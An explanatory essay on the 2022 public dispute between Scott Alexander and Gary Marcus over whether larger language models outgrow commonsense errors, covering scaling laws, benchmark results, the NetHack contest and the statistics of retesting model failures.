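# Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus on whether larger language models outgrow their failures, 2022 to 2026

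## Who disagreed in 2022, and about what?

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus spent about a week arguing in public over the mistakes of large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. Since 2019 Marcus had been collecting simple questions that the leading models got wrong. Alexander asked a newer model some of those questions, got mostly correct answers, and argued that such errors disappear as models grow. Marcus accepted most of the results but denied that they showed any understanding of the world.

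Alexander and Marcus each wrote two blog posts in the dispute. Their arguments are easier to judge if you know roughly how a language model works and why it can answer the same question sensibly on one attempt and absurdly on the next.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient, Marcus described a simple example from OpenAI's model GPT-2, which continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". GPT-2 had learned the association from patterns in 40 gigabytes of web text, without being given a table of cities and languages.

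A neural network stores such patterns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the software repeatedly compares the network's probabilities for the next word with the word the writer actually used, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion. GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, had 175 billion, or 117 times as many according to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It also learned by predicting the next word of internet text. Researchers use the term "scaling" for adding parameters, data and computing power without changing the basic method.

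Skill at predicting the next fragment of text is a poor guide to other skills. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports experiments in which people predicted web text less accurately than a model with 125 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of GPT-2. Yet when Marcus had GPT-2 complete a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five.

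A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text and has no particular tendency to treat a question as a request for an answer. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 a prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, ending "Where are my clothes?" GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." That is useless as an answer, but less strange as the next line of a rambling anecdote. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good responses, often also using human ratings of competing responses, until the most likely continuation of a question is an answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT was GPT-3 with this extra training. For *My Bet*, his first post of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried the dry-cleaner question on a newer GPT-3, which replied that the clothes were at the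 dry cleaner's. One correct reply cannot show whether the model had become better at keeping track of objects or only at recognizing a question.

Most programs pick words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, because text made only of the most likely words tends to be dull and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "Greek" 60 percent, "Latin" 30 percent and "Coptic" 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, those figures stay the same. At 0.5, they become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and near zero the program picks "Greek" practically every time. At 2, they move closer together, to about 47, 33 and 19.

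In 2020, Marcus told GPT-2 that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi was in Greece, then had it complete a sentence about the language the man most likely spoke. Three runs produced Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". This variation is a problem for anyone testing a model. If the right answer has a 60 percent chance, a single trial has a 40 percent chance of recording a failure, and a tester who later retries only the failures will find about 60 percent of them "fixed" even though the model hasn't changed.

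### The people and the posts

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. He isn't an AI researcher and didn't claim to be one. He called himself a "dumb pattern-matcher" who could only look at a few past cases and expect the future to resemble them.

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded two companies and sold one of them, the machine-learning firm Geometric Intelligence, to Uber. He thinks people are born with a good deal of mental structure, and he has long wanted AI to combine neural networks with explicit rules. Davis, a professor of computer science at the same university, specializes in common-sense reasoning. He and Marcus wrote the book *Rebooting AI* (2019) together. Alexander's posts mostly mention Marcus alone, and Marcus complained, reasonably, that much of the work under attack was equally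 Davis's.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, described email exchanges in which he and Alexander were struck mainly by what GPT-3 could do, while Marcus, Davis, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were struck mainly by its blunders.

The main publications came in this order:

- January 2020: Marcus's article on GPT-2 in The Gradient. It was out by the 27th, when The Next Web (2020) quoted it as recent.
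- 22 August 2020: Marcus and Davis's article on GPT-3, in MIT Technology Review.
- 10 March 2022: Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in the magazine Nautilus, on the limits of scaling.
- 7 June 2022: Alexander's first post, whose full title is *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. A flub, in his usage, is an error on a task that people find trivial.
- About 8 June 2022: the first reply from Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*
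- By 11 June 2022: Alexander's second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten.
- Within days of that: the second reply from Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*

The June dates are slightly uncertain. The June 7 date comes from the entry *Gary Marcus* in an automatically compiled index of Alexander's blog. In his first reply, Marcus wrote that Alexander's post had appeared "yesterday", and the SSC Podcast (2022) released a reading of the second post on June 11.

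The quarrel began over DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Alexander had been trying to get stained-glass designs out of it and had written that its silly mistakes would probably go away within months. A reader called Vitor told him this was naive because the mistakes came from the lack of any internal model of the world, and the two agreed to bet on it. In his first June post, Alexander explained why he had taken the bet, using Marcus's old lists of GPT failures as evidence. He soon dropped the subject, writing in *Open Thread 228* on Astral Codex Ten that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days and that he took this as a sign he should stop.

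### Two questions

The posts mix the question of whether later models stop making the errors on Marcus's lists with the question of whether scale alone produces reliable reasoning. Marcus more or less answered yes to the first and no to the second, and those answers are compatible.

Alexander stressed that his results did not "mean Marcus is wrong", though he suspected that Marcus might be. He gave the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching keywords. If a user typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation, ELIZA would greet them as if they had just arrived. Alexander wrote that somebody could build an ELIZA 2.0 without that fault, and a critic could still fairly say that the new program had nothing like human intelligence. But the results did undermine Marcus's choice of examples, because a question that the next GPT answers correctly cannot have tested a human ability that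 no GPT will ever have.

Marcus, too, conceded that for any given example "the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He was less sure about the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. He also expected that GPT-4, then unreleased, might make fewer glaring errors per attempt. But he saw no reason to think the cause of the errors had gone. In his view, the models erred because they lacked a world model, an internal representation of things, how they relate and what causes what. He thought newer models guessed better because they had absorbed more text showing how people string words together.

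Marcus defended himself by changing what counts as an error. Alexander had counted particular prompts. Marcus answered with kinds of problem, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a current model had solved any of them. Nobody could in June 2022, but solving a kind of problem is a much higher bar than answering a listed question, and a critic who can always retreat from the example to the category is hard to prove wrong. Alexander had tried to guard against the opposite trick, that OpenAI might have patched the published examples by hand. He checked each of the GPT-2 prompts against a conceptually similar one and found no sign of patching.

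Marcus and Alexander agreed that the next model, GPT-4, would still make mistakes. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis, given free access to it, would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed.

That left the second question, on which they differed in degree. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds that making existing neural networks bigger is enough, or nearly enough, to reach human-level intelligence. Alexander defended a weaker claim, that GPT-like systems keep improving with size and that nothing so far had ruled out their reaching human-level intelligence this way. He put himself "close to 50-50" on whether the strong form was true, while Marcus thought it probably false. Marcus was annoyed that Alexander had described him as claiming that GPT's failures *prove* the approach a dead end, when he had called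 them evidence, and Alexander changed the word. Alexander gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason across subjects as broadly as people do, would need no further paradigm shift, and Marcus gave 10 percent. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that his March 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, which is this second question.

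Pinker distinguished more bluntly than Alexander or Marcus did between fixing particular blunders and approaching general intelligence. On whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the last one, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more…* Even if it did, he argued, that would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. Pinker did not apply the same reasoning to the critics, but it limits their conclusions too. A blunder that survives into the next model shows that this much scale was not enough, but leaves open whether ten or a thousand times more would be.

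The two questions also need different tests. For the first, it is enough to run the old prompts on the new model several times each, because its outputs vary randomly, along with reworded versions. The test must also include prompts that the old model got right. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retried only the failures, so he could not notice whether the newer model missed questions that the older one could answer. The second question requires enough unpublished problems to measure how often a model fails, and some way to isolate the effect of size. Alexander described the system he tested as a bigger version of GPT-3. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which differed from the original GPT-3 by its instruction tuning, so some of the improvement that Alexander credited to size may have come from a change in the training.

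## What did Marcus mean by "hitting a wall"?

Marcus set out his case against relying on scale in an essay for Nautilus three months before his exchange with Alexander. The essay's title became far better known than its argument. In March 2024, Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he doubted many people had read anything beyond the title.

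Much of the essay is a history of the feud between researchers who favored neural networks, above all Geoffrey Hinton, and those who favored explicit rules. Without the history, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, and predicting words is not the same as comprehending them.
2. The laws are regularities that researchers have observed so far. Like Moore's law, the decades-long trend of ever denser computer chips, they may stop holding.
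3. Models even larger than GPT-3 were already improving little on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.
4. Symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols, works on cases unlike any that came before. Neural networks do well near their training examples and often fail far from them.
5. Symbol manipulation alone copes badly with images, speech and very large amounts of messy data, where neural networks excel.
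6. The best route to trustworthy AI is therefore a hybrid, or neurosymbolic system, that combines the two.

Marcus cared most about reliability. He was happy for his phone to use deep learning to find an old photo of a rabbit, because missing the photo would do no harm. He was much less happy about relying on it in cars, and described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, apparently because the scene was too unlike the system's training data.

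Marcus granted in June 2022 that the case against scaling could succeed even if the case for hybrids failed. He gave an 80 percent chance that AI would need symbol manipulation, slightly lower than his chance for a paradigm shift of any kind. He added that he might be right that a shift was needed but wrong about what it would be.

### What the scaling law predicts

Marcus summarized the scaling laws as a finding that more data makes better networks. The finding was broader than that. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, and found that a measure of error called the loss fell smoothly as they increased parameters, data or computing power, provided that the other two were not in short supply. For parameters, their formula was

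L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions, and Nc is a constant of about 88 trillion. L is the loss. To compute it, you take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next, then average over the text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero, while one that gave every correct word a 10 percent chance would have a loss of about 2.3.

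Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion multiplies the predicted loss by (1.5/175)^0.076, or about 0.70, which lowers it from 2.30 to 1.60. The typical probability assigned to the correct next word rises from about 10 percent to about 20 percent. Each doubling of the parameters lowers the loss by only 5 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

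The figure for GPT-3 is an extrapolation, since GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained. They guessed, very tentatively, that the loss might stop falling at around 1.7, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The formula's 1.60 is below that, so either the guess was too high or the formula fails somewhere before 175 billion parameters.

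Even if the 30 percent is right, it doesn't show which tasks the larger model can do. The loss is an average over every word, and few words depend on reasoning. Suppose a 100-word story contains one word that requires arithmetic, such as the number of trophies on a table. If the model's probability for the right number rises from 10 to 90 percent, the loss on that word falls by 2.2, but the average for the story falls by only 0.022, or about 1 percent. A model that has learned to count may therefore have almost the same loss as one that hasn't. A model could also cut its loss a good deal by getting better at spelling, names and style without getting better at counting.

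Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They suspected that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies produced it. So Marcus was right that the scaling laws do not measure comprehension, but comprehension may still improve as the loss falls. For example, to reliably predict the number of trophies in new stories, a model needs something that at least resembles counting.

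Marcus's point that the laws are only observed regularities was hardly controversial either. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off, and that it was hard to know when to trust them without a theory to explain them. But they thought the relations went "beyond mere observation" because they could use them to make predictions. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law.

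One of the 2020 estimates soon needed revising. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should build a model about 5.4 times larger. In 2022, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla put the figure at 3.2, which leaves more of the computing power for extra training data. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to the small size of its models. An empirical rule can be expected to need such corrections, and the trend it describes might end, but not necessarily soon, since Moore's law, which Marcus himself used as a comparison, held for decades.

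### What the larger models showed

Marcus argued that scaling had already begun to fail and that the wall was close. As evidence, he cited reports from DeepMind and Google on two new large models.

DeepMind's study is the better test of size because the researchers kept most other things the same. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models on the same data for the same number of words. The smallest had 44 million parameters and the largest, Gopher, had 280 billion. They compared Gopher on 152 tasks with the best of the smaller models, none of which had more than 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher was more than 25 percent better on 79 tasks, somewhat better on 57, and no better on the other 16.

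The results support Marcus best on reasoning. Mathematics and logic were among the areas that gained least from size, and Gopher did worse than smaller models on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that "scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs" on some mathematical and logical tasks. Common sense also improved little, but they attributed this largely to the smaller models already scoring well. All the models were still well behind people.

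The report found, however, that Gopher did better than its smaller relatives on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test made up of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Several earlier families of models, including GPT-3's, had done worse on the test as they grew. Gopher was also the first model to score well above chance on the multiple-choice version. The findings on toxicity were mixed. Larger models replied to toxic prompts with more toxic text, though this effect leveled off at around 7 billion parameters. Without such prompts, their text was no more toxic than that of smaller models, and they were better at recognizing toxic comments.

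The report as a whole seems to show progress rather than stagnation. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher got 60 percent right, against 43.9 percent for GPT-3. Gopher reached that level in 2021, and forecasters had not expected it until between June 2022 and June 2023.

Marcus concluded from Google's report that larger models are "more fluent, but no more trustworthy". That is about half right. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) compared chatbots with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters by having people rate their replies. The larger models' replies were more sensible, specific and interesting, though barely safer. But the larger models also did better on groundedness, the share of factual replies that an authoritative source supports, which is surely part of being trustworthy.

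Further training improved all of these measures. Thoppilan and colleagues used human ratings to teach LaMDA to filter its own replies, and they gave it a search tool, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation, the basic model drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who did most of his work before her first solo exhibition. The further-trained model ran a search, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a fact about her training in Japanese flower arrangement. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that, without the extra training, a model might need to be several orders of magnitude larger to give equally sensible replies. This is better evidence for Marcus than the line he took from the report, because it suggests that increasing size was an inefficient way to get some kinds of improvement.

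In June 2022 Marcus also cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests so large that its paper had 442 authors. As he reported it, performance rose with model size on many tasks but not on others, and the paper concluded that progress would need new approaches, "rather than scale alone". "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'," he wrote. DeepMind had already tested its Gopher model on 62 of the BIG-bench tasks, with similarly uneven results. Gopher scored 52.7 percent at spotting figures of speech, compared with 16.8 percent for the 7.1-billion-parameter model, but it did worse than a smaller model on a task about sequences of events in time. Larger models may still improve on some of the tasks that hadn't improved by 2022, so a list of those tasks identifies the wall only provisionally.

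By 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent on MMLU, higher than the 89.8 percent that Rae and colleagues gave for human experts. Researchers had also written harder replacements for the most difficult BIG-bench tasks, because leading models had nearly mastered many of the originals. Gopher's weak reasoning therefore did not show a permanent limit on language models, but it may still have shown a limit on what size alone can do, because the later models had extra kinds of training as well as more parameters and data.

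### Symbols, variables and binding

The positive half of the essay is about what neural networks lack. Marcus explained it with the equation x = y + 2. The letters are variables, or placeholders, and the plus sign is an operation. Assigning a value to a variable is called binding. If you bind y to 12, x is 14. If you bind y to 7,000,012, x is 7,000,014, even if nobody has ever added those numbers before. Most software works like this. The copy command in a word processor copies any stretch of text in any document, including one its programmers could never have imagined.

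Marcus distinguished having symbols from processing them by rules. He thought neural networks might well have symbols, since they typically represent each word by its own list of numbers, much as a computer represents the letter A by a fixed code. But he doubted that they apply general rules to those symbols. He thought they interpolate instead, estimating an answer from similar examples.

He had been making this argument since 1998, when he ran an experiment that he described to Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. He trained small neural networks to output whatever number they received as input, but showed them only even numbers, written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen before, but systematically failed on odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so the networks had never seen a number ending in 1. A person would probably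 have guessed the rule "repeat the input" after a few examples, but the networks had learned something that matched the rule only on the kind of number they were trained on.

The networks in this demonstration had a single hidden layer between input and output and were trained on very little data. The demonstration shows that a network can fit its examples well without finding the rule behind them, but it can't show that a far larger network, trained on a far wider range of examples, will never find one.

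Marcus wanted to combine explicit rules with learning from data, rather than go back to rules alone. His example was spell-checking. Programmers once wrote rules for the mistakes that people are likely to make, such as swapping two letters. A company with Google's data can instead look at how millions of users corrected themselves, without any theory of spelling. But Davis had noticed that Google also corrected "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", although presumably no user had ever typed that misspelling. Marcus concluded that you want both methods. He also argued that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and that programs built on explicit rules are easier to inspect and verify. He added that successful systems such as DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo already combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves.

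### The NetHack contest

Marcus's main evidence that symbols still had an advantage came from NetHack, a 1987 video game in which the player explores a dungeon made of text characters, fights monsters and tries to escape with an amulet. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so memorizing a route doesn't help. Facebook's AI researchers and their partners ran a NetHack contest at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, with separate prizes for programs that made substantial use of a neural network and for programs that used none.

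Programs without neural networks took the top three places. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organizers' report by Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), says the best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score almost three times that of the best neural entry. AutoAscend's best single game scored about five times as high as the neural entry's best. AutoAscend kept a record of the dungeon and switched between hand-written strategies. It stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting to heal when it was badly hurt. One of its food rules was to pray when faint with hunger, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

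Marcus called the result "a stunning upset" and suspected that the winner had succeeded because NetHack requires players to reason about things and their relations. The organizers attributed the win partly to the fact that people who wrote rules could put their own knowledge of NetHack straight into the program. The neural networks mostly had to discover good play by trial and error, in a game where rewards are rare, and nobody had a good way to give them the advice that human players look up online.

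The contest was Marcus's best case for combining neural networks with written rules, but it is also an awkward one, because a program with no neural network beat a program that combined them. The winning "neural" entry was a hybrid. It used written rules for exploring, eating and choosing what to do next, and a neural network only for fighting.

No program came close to winning the game, either. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was barely better than a beginner's, while people who complete the game average nearly 7 million. Hambro and colleagues also noted that the neural entries had improved almost fivefold on the previous year's baseline.

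Later work gives Marcus firmer support. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained neural networks on a large set of games played by AutoAscend, which reduced the networks' disadvantage in knowledge. They more than doubled the median score of earlier purely neural players that had learned from recorded games, but found that scaling was not enough to match the best symbolic programs. However, these networks were built to play games and were much smaller than GPT-3, so the result is only weak evidence about large language models.

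### Three readings of "wall"

"Hitting a wall" could mean that progress stops, or that it continues but each further gain requires more resources. It could also mean that scaling never produces some abilities, even as others keep improving.

Most of the mockery targeted the claim that progress stops. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalled a joke by Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. The title encouraged that reading, but the text doesn't really support it, and ends with Marcus feeling optimistic about AI "for the first time in 40 years" because interest in hybrids was growing. In June 2022 he wrote that he had no doubt language models still had at least a little room to improve. In his 2024 review he said he would slightly soften the title, to make clear that progress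 in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them. A year later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he said he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be, and admitted he hadn't foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from online sources, might work.

The essay does cautiously support the idea of diminishing returns, since Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching" that point. He later told Hoffmann that he had coined the phrase in the essay, but Kaplan and colleagues had used it in 2020, in the paper he was criticizing, because diminishing returns follow directly from their formula. If the wall is just the 5 percent per doubling that the formula predicts, believers in scaling had known about it all along. A more interesting claim would be that useful abilities were starting to fall behind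 the trend, but the Gopher results showed that only for some tasks. Marcus went further in 2025, writing that adding data and computing power no longer brought "the massive returns it once did". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that Stanford's long-running study of AI had also found scaling to be hitting limits. AI can still improve quickly by other means even if scaling hits limits.

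Marcus seems to have meant that some abilities won't come from scale alone, a reading that fits both the essay and nearly everything he has written since. After the 2025 NeurIPS conference, he wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that his target was the belief named in that slogan, and he listed hallucinations, factuality, reasoning, unusual cases and generalization as problems that more data would not cure. In a post on X in May 2026, Marcus (2026) denied that the "hitting a wall" essay had been about AI's upper limits. He said it had argued that scaling language models would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence and that developers would need symbolic tools. He called its substance "100% correct", which is too generous given what the DeepMind and Google reports found about truthfulness and groundedness. By November his emphasis had moved to money. In *The great Generative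 AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allowed that reliability might be improving but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors were putting in.

This version of the claim is much more defensible than the title, but the word "alone" makes it much harder to test. If a model with extra training or tools learns to reason well, Marcus can say that the extras did it. To his credit, in June 2022 he named a result that would change his mind. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3, with nothing else added, could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. But developers had already begun adding other kinds of training to GPT-3 by then, and they have little reason to build the plain, enormous model that his test requires.

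## Did newer versions of GPT fix the failures Marcus had listed?

Alexander's test was far simpler than the one Marcus said would change his mind. He typed some of Marcus's published failures into the newest GPT-3 available to him in June 2022, and most of the answers had improved. Davis and Marcus then ran their whole GPT-3 list on the newer model and found only a slight improvement. The two results are largely compatible, and they differ mainly because Alexander retried only failures and partly because he graded more generously.

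### Alexander's fifteen prompts

Nine of the prompts came from Marcus's article on GPT-2, and six from his and Davis's article on GPT-3. Alexander printed the old and new answers on Astral Codex Ten. Six of the fifteen pairs, shortened, were:

| Prompt | Older answer | Newer GPT-3's answer | Alexander's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| You put one cookie on each of four plates. The total is | GPT-2: "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" | 4 | Right |
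| I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent | GPT-2: Spanish | Spanish (the speaker is a proud Latina in law enforcement) | Doubtful |
| I left my keys in a pub and went home. My keys are now | GPT-2: on an "old genie in a little tower in England" | In my purse | Wrong |
| You pour a little grape juice into your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell it. You are very thirsty. So you | GPT-3: drink it, and "are now dead" | Take a sip to see if the grape juice has ruined the taste | Right |
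| I dropped my clothes off at the dry cleaner's and haven't picked them up. Where are they? | GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
| You are a lawyer. Your suit pants are stained, but your French bathing suit is clean. You decide to wear | GPT-3: the bathing suit, and a bailiff shows you into court | The bathing suit, which is normally inappropriate but which you could defend to the court | Half right |

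Of the nine GPT-2 prompts, Alexander marked five as right and two as wrong. In one wrong answer, a broken bottle still held a third of a liter after all the water had come out. He was unsure about the answer on Trenton and the one about an anvil that makes your foot "tend to bleed", so he put the total at five to seven. On the six GPT-3 prompts, he gave the newer model 4.5 points. He gave it no points for a story about buying a toy top for Jack, who already has one, in which a character says Jack "will like a bottom".

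The newer model's answer to the Trenton question shouldn't count as a fix, because GPT-2 had also answered "Spanish". Alexander argued that the answer was reasonable, since Americans don't normally tell one another in English that they speak fluent English. He may well be right, but then GPT-2 hadn't failed the question in the first place. Without Trenton, the newer model fixed five or six of the nine.

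Alexander was also fairly generous in grading the Hamburg example. He marked the newer model right for having the speaker claim fluent German, though it then had her say she was not a native speaker, which is odd for someone who grew up in Hamburg.

### When is an odd answer a mistake?

Alexander made a similar defense of the keys answer. He argued that people who say where their keys are "now" usually mean that the keys have moved. He asked the model where keys left in a bar would be the next morning, and got the answer that they would be gone. When he wrote the problem as an explicit question and answer, the model placed the keys on the table in the bar.

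Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, tested this defense by giving five of the disputed prompts to people. Of the 15 people who completed the lawyer story, six put the lawyer in the bathing suit, seven chose pants, and two avoided the problem. About a third of the answers to the Trenton, Hamburg and Mykonos prompts named something other than the obvious language. One answer to the Mykonos prompt was Dothraki, a language invented for *Game of Thrones*. Half of the people who completed the keys prompt moved the keys out of the pub, including one who put them at the bottom of the ocean.

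Chen went too far in declaring GPT-3 the winner. His sample was tiny. He wrote that 15 people saw each prompt, but he printed only five answers for each language prompt and ten for the keys. More importantly, the person who wrote "Dothraki" was joking and could have said which language people speak on Mykonos. One person who chose the bathing suit hoped the judge wouldn't hold the lawyer in contempt, whereas the original GPT-3 had the bailiff show the lawyer in as if nothing were wrong. The study does show that a strange ending can come from ignorance or from a sense of humor, which makes an unfinished story a poor test of common sense and a direct question a better one.

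But direct questions can be reworded too, and a tester who keeps rewording them will often get the result he wants. Alexander stopped once the model had put the keys in the right place. Davis (2022) looked for failures instead in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. One answer was nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. In other versions, the model suggested a defibrillator and Judgment Day. When Davis asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, it correctly said no. The word "when" implies that the cow will come back, and the model tended to answer as if that were true. Davis acknowledged that he had somewhat cherry-picked these results for failure and had left out about ten correct answers to variants of another story.

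### The full list, run again

The six GPT-3 prompts that Alexander retried came from a list of all 157 tests that Marcus and Davis ran, published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). Most of the tests came in pairs, with the same prompt run at two settings. In June 2022, Davis and Marcus ran 80 of the prompts once each on a newer model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*).

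| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| text-davinci-002, June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

"Flawed" meant far-fetched but not absolutely wrong, or badly written. Davis and Marcus agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and kept to the subject better. Its mistakes had become subtler but still counted as mistakes on a strict scale.

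A rise from 45 to 50 percent could easily be luck. The usual way to judge this is to compare the difference with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance from one pair of samples to another. Here it is

√(0.45 × 0.55/157 + 0.50 × 0.50/80) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 5-point rise itself. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse to 18 points better. Davis and Marcus's result therefore doesn't show that the newer model had improved, but it doesn't show that it hadn't. The calculation is only rough, because it treats the tests as independent when most of the prompts appear twice in the 2020 figures and again in 2022.

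The 45 percent also combines very different results from two settings. At a temperature of 0, where the program always picks the most likely continuation, the original GPT-3 succeeded on 48 of 82 tests, or 59 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, it succeeded on 23 of 75, or 31 percent. Davis and Marcus ran the newer model at 0.7, and its 50 percent was 19 points above the old model's result at that temperature, a gain unlikely to be luck, but 9 points below the old result at 0. The comparison at 0.7 is fairer but still inexact, because the 2020 setting also included a penalty on repeating words, which may have pushed the old model off the subject.

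The newer model also usually wrote more, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. In one story, Grace has to give away a dog because Katie is severely allergic to it. The model had a friend adopt the dog, then added that the dog and Katie had "been best friends ever since". Davis and Marcus noted that the model had been doing great until then, but marked the answer as a failure.

Marcus and Davis's best-known example of backsliding, where a newer model fails a question that an older one got right, is about frogs. Six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The original GPT-3 correctly answered seven, and text-davinci-002 answered five. Since each model had only one try, this is weak evidence by itself. A better example is a set of walking directions in which reaching a Masonic lodge means you have gone too far. The original GPT-3 got this right at both settings, and Marcus and Davis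 had called it one of the model's more impressive successes. The newer model's answer was to walk farther north after reaching the lodge.

Still, the newer model seldom did worse on questions that the old model had answered reliably. Of the 18 prompts the old model had passed at both settings, the newer one got 15 right, gave flawed answers to two, and failed only the one about the lodge.

Alexander's model could add one trophy to two, but arithmetic remained poor. In an example from Davis and Marcus, someone starts with 15 trophies, sells five and adds one, which leaves 11. The old model gave 15 and the newer one gave 16.

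### Retrying only the failures

In their report, Davis and Marcus called Alexander's choice to retry only the failures "tipping the scales". Retrying only the failures hides any deterioration and can make an unchanged model seem to improve.

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It misses about 50, and when you retry only those, it seems to have fixed about 25. If you had retried all 100, it would also have missed about 25 that it got right the first time, and the total number of misses would still have been about 50.

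With only six questions, luck matters a great deal. A model with a 50% chance of answering each one correctly would get at least four right about a third of the time.

The size of the effect depends on how consistent the old model was. If p is the chance that the model answers a given question correctly, the expected share of failures that it will "fix" when asked again, with no change to the model, is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the questions, divided by the sum of (1 − p). This share is one half if every p is 0.5, and zero if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong.

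The original GPT-3 was somewhere in between. Marcus and Davis tried 75 prompts, counting a few near-duplicates, at temperatures of 0.7 and 0. GPT-3 failed 46 of them at least once, but passed 22 of those 46 at the other temperature. It passed 18 of the 41 prompts it failed at 0.7 when the temperature was 0, but only four of the 26 it failed at 0 when the temperature was 0.7.

Two of Alexander's six prompts were among the 22. One asked how to get a dining table through a narrow doorway. GPT-3's published answer was to cut the door in half with a table saw, but at the other setting it had suggested taking the table apart. The other prompt was about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. The published answer changed the subject to the founding of a cremation association, while the unpublished one sensibly had the cigarette butt get stuck in the glass. So two of the four answers Alexander marked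 as fully right were to questions the original GPT-3 could already answer. They look like fixes because the magazine article had printed the worse of GPT-3's two answers to each.

This can't explain his whole result. Five of his six failures occurred at a temperature of 0, and failures at that setting seldom went away at the other one. The original model was also wrong about the grape juice at both settings.

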